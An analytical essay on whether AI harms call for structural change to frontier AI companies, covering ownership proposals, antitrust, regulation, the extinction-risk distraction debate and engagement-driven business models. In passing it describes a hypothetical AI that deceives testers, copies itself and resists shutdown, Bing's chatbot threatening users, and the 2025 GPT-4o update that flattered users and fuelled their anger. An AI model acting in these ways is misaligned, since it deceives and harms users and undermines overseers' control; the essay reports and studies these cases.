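# Does concern about AI harms imply structural change to large technology companies?

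## The question, and what counts as structural change

Some people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that the companies that build it must change how they earn money, who owns them or who governs them. Others think regulation, a ban on the most dangerous work, or an agreement among executives and officials would be enough, and would leave the companies much as they are. Both views appear in debates about the damage AI does today and in debates about human extinction.

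People who share a concern about AI can disagree sharply about the remedy, as an exchange in mid-2026 shows. Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, asked in the New York Times whether a handful of billionaires should determine humanity's future, and proposed that the public take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, replied the following week in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026). They agreed with the senator that the concentration of power and wealth among technology owners was the most urgent risk AI poses, but reached a "vastly different conclusion". They argued that a government that owns half of a company profits when the company's value rises, and so has a motive to remove rules and hold back competitors. They preferred to tax the companies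 and to set up a public option, an AI model that public institutions build and run in competition with private ones.

### How the companies earn money and who controls them

The argument concerns a small group of frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the technology industry, named six key players in its report *Artificial Power*: Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google).

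Their business models differ. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also rent out computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and charge for usage, and they have relied heavily on money from investors. According to AI Now's figures from 2025, OpenAI had a loss of $5 billion and a valuation of $300 billion. In June 2026, Sanders and Schneier described both companies as racing towards trillion-dollar valuations.

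Mark Zuckerberg holds enough shareholder votes to control Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold enough to control Google's parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that the founders of both companies started them because they feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI, and argue that market incentives then co-opted the newcomers as well. If they are right, the founders' good intentions were not enough, which is one reason critics focus on how companies are structured.

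### Present harms and existential risk

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation or psychological injury to users. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI built its database by copying billions of images from Facebook and similar sites, and by 2023 American police had run nearly a million searches with it (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). A lawsuit over the copying ended in a $50 million settlement.

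Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Any example has to be hypothetical, such as a system that pursues a goal its designers never intended, deceives the people who test it, copies itself onto machines they do not control and gathers enough power that nobody can switch it off. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 entries from 74 published lists of AI risks, including risks of this kind and far more mundane ones.

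Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that it is a caricature to divide people into two camps, one worried about extinction and the other about discrimination, that want different things from technology companies. On their account, both sides believe that these companies usually do not take responsibility seriously, and both count competitive pressure and limited accountability among the root causes of harm. A person's view on whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic also need not follow from the harm that worries them most. The paper maps a public debate and does not measure how many people hold each view, but it gives good reason not to infer which remedy a person favors from the harm they fear.

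### Four kinds of response

Structural change is a change to a company's business model, ownership, size or internal governance. Any of these can change without the others. A company that drops advertising and charges subscribers has a new business model under the same owners. Ownership changes when a state takes shares, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that holds shares and other assets on the public's behalf.

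Size is mainly a matter for antitrust (called competition law outside the United States), the law against monopoly and against agreements that restrict competition. One antitrust tool is structural separation, which AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* defines as breaking up big companies so that they cannot own several stages of a supply chain. For instance, a firm that rents out computing power might have to stay out of the market for AI models. Internal governance covers who sits on the board and whose interests the directors must serve. The essay *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) includes a proposal that corporations owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care, to people beyond their majority shareholders.

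Conduct regulation tells companies what they must or must not do without changing their ownership or form. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires developers of generative AI to make digital watermarking possible. The long-standing worry about such law is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to favor the industry it is meant to control. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay from an earlier stage of the debate, raised this worry about rules that Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman were then promoting, arguing that compliance would be expensive and the rules would therefore probably protect the leading companies from start-ups.

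A ban on some AI development is also a rule about conduct, but it belongs in a separate category because it ends some of a company's work, whatever safeguards the company offers, rather than shaping how the company does it. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison.

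Elite discussion means talks and legally non-binding pledges and agreements among executives, officials and experts. It includes the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which critics said distracted from present harms, and the 2026 calls from inside the industry to slow AI development.

A tax on data centres' energy use and a public option are not structural change in the sense above, although either might push a company to restructure itself later. The tax changes what a company pays without telling it what to do, and the public option adds a rival but leaves every existing company intact. Writers often use "structural" more widely. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* counts taxation and redistribution among its "structural reforms", alongside antitrust enforcement, so a reader who takes the word to mean changes to a company's form will overestimate how much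 restructuring it proposes.

### Who holds which view

- The AI Now Institute holds that the problem lies in the companies' power and business model, and that judging AI products one at a time misses it.
- Senator Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies and vote the shares, and would make firms split their AI business from the rest, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*; he also wants the ban just described.
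- Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier favour taxes and a public option, and would have the United States nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them.
- The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, recommends patience and the laws already on the books, and has attacked the senator's two bills in R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* (2026) and R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).
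- Executives of frontier companies have mostly asked for safety rules and for coordination between companies and governments, though Sanders and Schneier think the industry's billionaires are open to a public stake because they expect favourable policy in return.
- Campaigners for a ban want the law to stop every company, whoever owns it, from building AI far beyond human ability.

### From a harm to a change of structure

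Concern about a harm implies structural change only if four things are true:

1. The harm is real, or likely enough to act on.
2. Some feature of company structure causes or sustains it.
3. Changing that feature would reduce it.
4. No less drastic measure would do as well at lower cost.

How likely a harm must be to justify action depends on its size. A one per cent chance of extinction would justify much more than a one per cent chance of a wrongly refused loan. People also disagree about how likely the harms are. Bristow and colleagues suggest that disagreement about the probability of AI escaping human control is arguably one of the root differences between those who fear extinction and those who concentrate on present harms.

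The link from structure to harm is the easiest part to skip. A useful check is to imagine the same technology in the hands of a differently organised company and ask whether the harm would remain. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* offers a case where the answer is clearly no. An AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the managers of the practice could hand that doctor five times the patients and fire the other four. The software is the same either way, and the incentives of the people who run the practice decide between the two. (Those are the incentives of the practice, though, and not of the company that made the software, so even here it takes a further argument to reach OpenAI or Google.)

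The same check gives a different result for other harms. If an AI system escapes control because nobody yet knows how to give it the right goals, a public laboratory could lose control of it just as a private company could. Structure does matter if haste is part of the cause, for example because rival companies release systems before testing them properly.

Published lists of AI risks are little help with this question. Slattery and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the risks in these lists were attributed to AI systems and 38 per cent to human decisions. Their scheme for classifying causes has no category for how a company is organised. The percentages are shares of the risks described, and do not measure how often each harm occurs or how severe it is. Showing that structure causes a particular harm requires evidence about that harm.

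A structural feature can cause a harm that the proposed change would not cure. Sanders and Schneier, for example, accept that the pursuit of profit does damage but object to the senator's fund, arguing that a government shareholder would pursue profit too. The drawbacks of a remedy are a separate matter, and they include delay, lost benefits and the chance that the remedy fails.

The four conditions apply only to arguments that start from harm. Senator Sanders also says that AI is built on the collective knowledge of humanity, so the public should share in the wealth it produces. That is a claim about fairness, and it doesn't depend on whether AI causes harm.

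### A biased hiring tool

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and marks women down. The harm is real, so the argument for restructuring the company passes step 1.

Curl and Rozenshtein list three ways for bias to enter such a system: unrepresentative training data, social prejudice that the data reflect, and the objective that the developers set. Suppose the company trained the tool on the past decisions of an employer that preferred men. A charity or a government agency that trained a tool on the same records would get much the same result. The argument then fails at step 2, because the company's structure did not cause the bias.

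A critic can repair the argument. The seller's customers are employers, and rejected applicants pay it nothing. AI Now also points out that people judged by automated systems often cannot see those systems at work. The seller therefore has little commercial reason to look for bias, so its business model may sustain bias that it did not cause. This version of the argument is better and gets past step 2.

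It still has to get past step 4, because a law could require the seller to check for bias. Illinois has a statute against discriminatory AI in hiring, and California has issued rules for automated employment systems. Colorado went further in May 2024 with an act that requires developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against discrimination, including risk management programmes and impact assessments. One difficulty with such laws is that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which are incompatible. But a new owner would have to choose among the same definitions, so this difficulty does not favour restructuring. If the law works, it deals with the bias at a fraction of the cost of changing who owns the company or how it earns its money.

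A conduct law for hiring tools is less certain to work than it looks on paper. Colorado's lawmakers postponed their act until at least June 2026 and spent two years trying to scale it back. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* attributes this to regret over vague and costly mandates, and argues that civil rights and consumer protection laws already do much of what the act was meant to do. The governor's statement on signing the act gives some support to that explanation, since it warned of a "complex compliance regime". AI Now's general argument suggests another explanation, that milder measures will keep stalling because the public cannot hold the largest firms to account until it confronts their power. If that is true of hiring tools, a conduct law that would in principle do as well as structural change is not really available, and the case for structural change survives step 4. The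 delay in Colorado fits both explanations. To choose between them, we would need to know who pressed for the delay and whether a less powerful industry would have got it.

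## Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from companies

Some critics of the industry think that warnings about human extinction, as well as the power of the largest firms, keep AI laws weak. They argue that the warnings draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from the companies that sell today's systems. If they are right, people who fear extinction will tend to overlook how the companies are organised, and officials who share the fear will settle for pledges and safety research. Structural change would then lose support for reasons unrelated to its merits.

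### The letters of 2023 and the replies

In late March 2023 more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks. They described AI laboratories as caught in an "out-of-control race" (Popular Science, *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*). They asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the laboratories and independent experts to use that time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). The signatories criticised how the companies competed, but they did not ask for changes to who owned them or how they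 earned money.

The letter cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, "Stochastic Parrots", and the paper's authors objected within days. Their reply appeared on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote that the harms of AI are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters.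 (The Musk Foundation was a major donor.)

The DAIR statement blamed corporations, but its remedy was not structural either. It called on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, all of which can be addressed by rules on company conduct.

In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google. He gave his age as one reason, but Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he had also changed his mind about how humans compare with digital intelligence. Hinton then said on CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, whom Google had fired in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on harms to marginalised people, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. The magazine Fast Company asked Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, about this remark.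 Hasnain reports in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that she found it "stunning" for anyone to say this about harms that Black people, women and disabled people already feel most acutely. According to the interview's headline, she thinks the biggest risk lies with the corporations that control AI.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May. In a single sentence, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its more than 350 signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Hinton (Goudarzi, 2023). DAIR reissued its March reply the same day, and one of its engineers, Dylan Baker, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest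 AI doomsday warning*. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, answered that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

In August, two academics who had helped write the statement and collect signatures gave a fuller answer in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023). They pointed out that most signatories did not work for industry, and argued that present harms and extinction risk have common root causes, a view that Bristow and colleagues later attributed to both camps. One cause is technical, since nobody knows how to build systems that reliably do what their makers intend. For instance, an American health system wanted to allocate care by need, but its algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. The other cause is competitive pressure combined with limited accountability.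 Microsoft, for example, rushed out its Bing chatbot, which went on to threaten and insult users.

This answer returns attention to the companies, because competition and weak accountability are features of firms and markets. Brauner and Chan proposed democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control over critical decisions, and a shift of money from making AI smarter to making it safer. These measures stop short of structural change, because a company could accept all of them and keep its owners and business model. One of Brauner and Chan's examples also counts against blaming the profit motive. The Dutch tax administration, a public body that had automated its fraud checks for efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud on the basis of AI risk profiles and pushed them into poverty.

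None of these people offered evidence for or against the claim that extinction warnings distract. The claim could mean that the public worries less about present harms after hearing the warnings, or that legislators, funders and researchers spend less time and money on those harms. Researchers have tested the first possibility directly.

### What extinction warnings do to public concern

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about existential risk, another about immediate harms such as bias, and the third about the benefits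 of AI. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment measured "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question combined two things, so the second experiment asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third used all three measures. The table gives the effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. The last column is a P-value adjusted for the number of tests, and researchers conventionally treat an effect as real only if this value is below 0.05.

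| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
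| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. Instead, six of the seven ratings rose, although only one of those rises is statistically reliable. In the third experiment, people in every group still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

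The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance. People who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, as the critics would predict. The third experiment did not reproduce the fall. Its estimate and unadjusted P-value of 0.45 imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large drop among Americans looks unlikely. But the third experiment had no British participants, who had made up half of the second. The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

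A bigger gap for anyone interested in companies is that nobody asked participants who was to blame for the harms they rated. Someone might stay just as worried about biased software and still come to see AI as a force with its own momentum rather than the product of a few firms. That shift is closer to what Whittaker and the DAIR authors feared, and the published results do not address it.

This kind of experiment also cannot show how the warnings affect agendas, funding or law. A participant can rate two harms highly without choosing between them, but a committee with one free afternoon has to pick a subject, and a foundation with a fixed budget has to turn some applicants down. The participants also read five headlines once, whereas officials heard the warnings for months, often from the heads of the companies.

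### Concern without priority

Polls suggest that extinction warnings do not dominate the public's view of AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that in various polls around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has held steady. It also draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland), in which 60 per cent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. When asked about important problems in general, though, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

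In a rare result about companies, 42 per cent of respondents to the same survey believed that AI developers do not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent believed that they do. Distrust of the companies was therefore common two years after the extinction statement, but we cannot tell from the survey whether it would have been more common without the statement.

Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which messages might move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them to 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic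 groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This is evidence about which appeals might get people to act, not about whether extinction warnings distract them from present harms, since nobody in the test heard about extinction and then rated a present harm. Participants also had to pick one of four messages as the most compelling, so the method would produce a ranking even if concern about one harm always increased concern about the rest. And people may not act on a message they find compelling. In focus groups, the researchers found that people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected this worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

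The result makes it less plausible that extinction warnings distract the public from companies, because a theme that so few people find compelling is unlikely to crowd out the others. Search data also suggest this. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after both letters of 2023, and that searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. But they also note that when the public gives an issue low priority, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. If extinction warnings do divert attention from companies, this would matter most in legislatures and foundations.

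### A model of scarce attention, and the objections to it

Four AI researchers, including a vice president at Google, give the most explicit account of how extinction warnings might distract institutions. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and money spent on one problem is not available for another. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a topic that catches on with some of them soon occupies many. Extinction has an advantage over other topics because anyone who treats it as infinitely bad, and multiplies that by any probability above zero, will rank it above every ordinary harm.

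Richards and colleagues argue that rules designed for superintelligence (AI better than people at almost any cognitive task) address capabilities that do not yet exist, and may get in the way of dealing with existing problems. For example, limiting the open release of AI models might help keep a future system under control, but it could also make it harder to see how AI works and to prevent monopolies. They think that attention to present harms, by contrast, does not hinder work on preventing extinction, and may even help it.

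The weak point in this argument is the assumption that time spent on extinction would otherwise go to other AI harms. A senator who starts reading about extinction may read less about bias, or may read less about an unrelated subject such as farm subsidies. The senator may also become interested in AI for the first time and read about both extinction and bias.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument formally and then press this objection. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: hype and investment grow, executives dominate policy debates, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians legislate for the future. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether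 it would distract from present harms.

In most cases, Swoboda and colleagues find no causal link between extinction warnings and the effects blamed on them. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute both the investment and the alarm to ChatGPT's success. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they did so by playing down risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 review by Grunewald, who found that searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown since the warnings and that AI ethics organisations were still receiving grants. The 2023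 British AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, but Grunewald considers that natural for an international meeting, much as climate summits discuss global warming more than local air pollution.

These objections defeat the claim that extinction warnings have pushed present harms off the agenda. They do not rule out a smaller effect, because laws and grants for present harms might have been more plentiful without the warnings. To find out, someone would have to compare committee time, budgets or bills with what would otherwise have happened, and neither side has done so. Swoboda and colleagues themselves allow for some trade-offs. A developer who worries mainly about present harms might put effort into cleaning biased material out of training data, for example, and one who worries mainly about extinction might think that pointless. (Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life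 Institute, which published the pause letter.)

### What senators heard

Records of what legislators heard offer a more direct test. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six public hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. (Leading senators also held closed forums with executives and others in 2023.) The witnesses included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, the president of Microsoft, and executives from IBM and NVIDIA, along with professors, media executives and a state official. Leach says that ten of sixteen participants came from the technology industry, which does not match her total of 21, but industry was clearly the largest group in the first three hearings.

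She identifies three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators adopted, and extinction is not one of them. The first was that AI will bring enormous benefits, which made present harms seem acceptable. Altman spoke of tools that might one day help to cure cancer and admitted that current systems could not, but senators tended to leave out that admission. The second was that AI is inevitable. An NVIDIA executive told the subcommittee that the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. The third was that American AI carries American values and has to stay ahead of China's, which was an argument for light regulation. IBM's witness asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than the technology itself.

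The second idea, that AI was unstoppable, worked against both the people who feared extinction and the people who wanted to curb the companies. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. He still said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. On Leach's reading, this belief kept Blumenthal from considering either slower development or limits on the companies' power.

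Leach's method limits what we can conclude from this. She grouped passages of testimony into themes and gave representative examples, but did not count how often each theme came up. She was also looking for ideas that drew on faith in technological progress or served the industry's view of the public interest, so she might have passed over talk of extinction that did neither. Two of the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the pause letter.

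Other accounts of why oversight weakened agree with hers, however. The AI Now Institute describes an aggressive campaign to portray regulation as hostile to innovation, a complete reversal of the federal government's position, and growing reluctance to regulate in the European Union. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the claim that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and argues that both companies and governments use it to dismantle rules. Neither explanation depends on extinction warnings, because a race with China is a reason to leave companies alone whether the danger is a biased hiring tool or human extinction.

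### Safety as an argument against law

Companies may also use the language of safety to avoid regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that technical safety measures can shape law much as lobbying does. Its main example is the evaluation, a test of whether an AI model has dangerous abilities. Companies promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, and present their evaluations as rigorous enough to detect when it does. But they also tell legislators that the science of evaluation is too young to support binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to California in 2024 that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023. Together, the two claims support the case for voluntary commitments and more research, and companies pay for some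 of that research.

Yew and Judge claim that the safety measures can have a second use. They do not say that the measures fail or that companies adopt them in bad faith. Their claim is useful, but the Californian example does not show that extinction warnings displace laws on present harms. Amodei was writing about SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. His company was using the immaturity of safety science to argue for a looser version of a bill against the same dangers that extinction warnings describe.

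The same letter fits poorly with a popular version of the distraction claim. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry. In 1953, cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do the reverse and fill the debate with future dangers, which makes present ones look small and presents the companies as the only people able to control what they have built. Yet "more research is needed" is a fair summary of what Anthropic and OpenAI told governments about evaluations. The industry seems to have kept the tobacco companies' argument and to use it on catastrophic risk as well.

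Kayser-Bril's best evidence concerns Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. European Commission documents on AI risk from 2021 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in a speech, and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. He says she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. The speech shows a leader moving straight from extinction to self-regulation, but not that one led to the other. The pressure for competitiveness that AI Now describes could explain the later retreat on its own. Not all politicians have followed her. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned against letting them distract policymakers.

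Müller and Spielkamp suggest in AlgorithmWatch's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, that companies might welcome talk of extinction because it costs them nothing. Their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Rules on discrimination or working conditions, however, would cost them money now.

The extinction warning draws attention away from companies, but not every law that might follow from it would. Musk signed the pause letter but, as Kayser-Bril notes, did not pause, and neither did any other executive who signed. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would no longer let them choose whether to pause, and few rules on biased software would cost a frontier company as much.

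## How the way a company earns money can produce harm

A harm from AI is a reason for structural change only if some feature of a company causes or sustains it. The business model is an obvious candidate because it affects the product through ordinary decisions. The company earns money from, for example, ad clicks or monthly subscriptions. Managers choose a metric that tends to rise with revenue, such as how many users return the next week, and engineers train or tune the model to raise it.

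None of these numbers shows how much users benefit, which is hard to measure. People return to chatbots that flatter them as well as to ones that solve their problems. A company can't distinguish the two by counting return visits, and it may have little incentive to try.

### Attention and fees

Suppose that a person who uses a chatbot for *t* hours a day gets a benefit worth 4*t* − *t*² dollars. The first hour is worth $3 and the second adds another $1. Beyond two hours, more use does harm, for example by cutting into sleep. One company earns $1 from advertisers for each hour of attention. Another charges a flat daily fee, and the user will cancel if the fee exceeds the benefit.

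| Hours a day | User's benefit | Advertising revenue | Highest possible fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $1 | $3 |
| 2 | $4 | $2 | $4 |
| 3 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| 4 | $0 | $4 | $0 |

The advertising company gains by pushing use towards four hours, beyond which the user would be better off without the chatbot and would presumably leave. The company that charges a fee does best at two hours, which is also best for the user. It might charge the full $4 and keep the whole benefit for itself, but the benefit would still exist, whereas in the advertising case the last two hours of use destroy it.

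This argument for fees assumes that users know what the chatbot is worth to them, but in practice they renew a subscription because of the benefit they feel. Suppose flattery makes every hour feel $2 better than it is. The felt benefit is then 6*t* − *t*², which peaks at $9 after three hours. The subscription company now wants three hours of use, and can charge up to $9 for something worth $3. The advertising company also gains from flattery, because its user stays until the felt benefit runs out at six hours. That user actually loses $12 a day, while the subscriber loses up to $6.

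So a fee may do less damage than advertising and still not protect the user. The numbers are invented, and real users may eventually notice that they have been overpaying. But the example suggests checking whether the evidence shows that training on users' approval makes a chatbot seem better than it is, and whether this happens only where advertisers pay.

### The flattering update of 2025

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company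 began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI trains a model of this kind by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company then tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes OpenAI's first statement, which admitted that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

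Advertising cannot explain this episode, because ChatGPT had no ads. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said the company had "no active plans to pursue advertising" (Search Engine Land's *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising*). The update is a real example of the problem with the subscription case, in which a company without advertisers still ends up increasing the benefit users feel.

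It is less clear that revenue was the motive. A thumbs-down usually signals a problem, so a charity running a chatbot might well train on the same feedback. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the sycophancy clearly went against the company's own specification for its models, which has a section on avoiding it. This looks more like a loss of control over training than a plan to make money. The quick withdrawal also suggests that blatant flattery is bad for business. Milder flattery that users enjoyed and nobody mocked would have given OpenAI much less reason to act.

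### Training on approval and engagement

Meta has published a more direct test of how users' approval affects a model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured approval by the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week.

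The team trained one model to predict hearts, then used its predictions as a reward when training the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million real prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
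| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also became less helpful, as rated by a model trained on experts' preferences. This shows the gap between felt and actual benefit in a live product. However, only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the signal reflects the tastes of a small minority.

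People often put a heart on a farewell, so the version with the most weight on hearts learned to end conversations early and sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues treated this as a defect and preferred the middle version. Because ending conversations early works against a company that wants long ones, Meta had a commercial reason to correct this distortion, but it would have had less reason to correct one that kept people talking.

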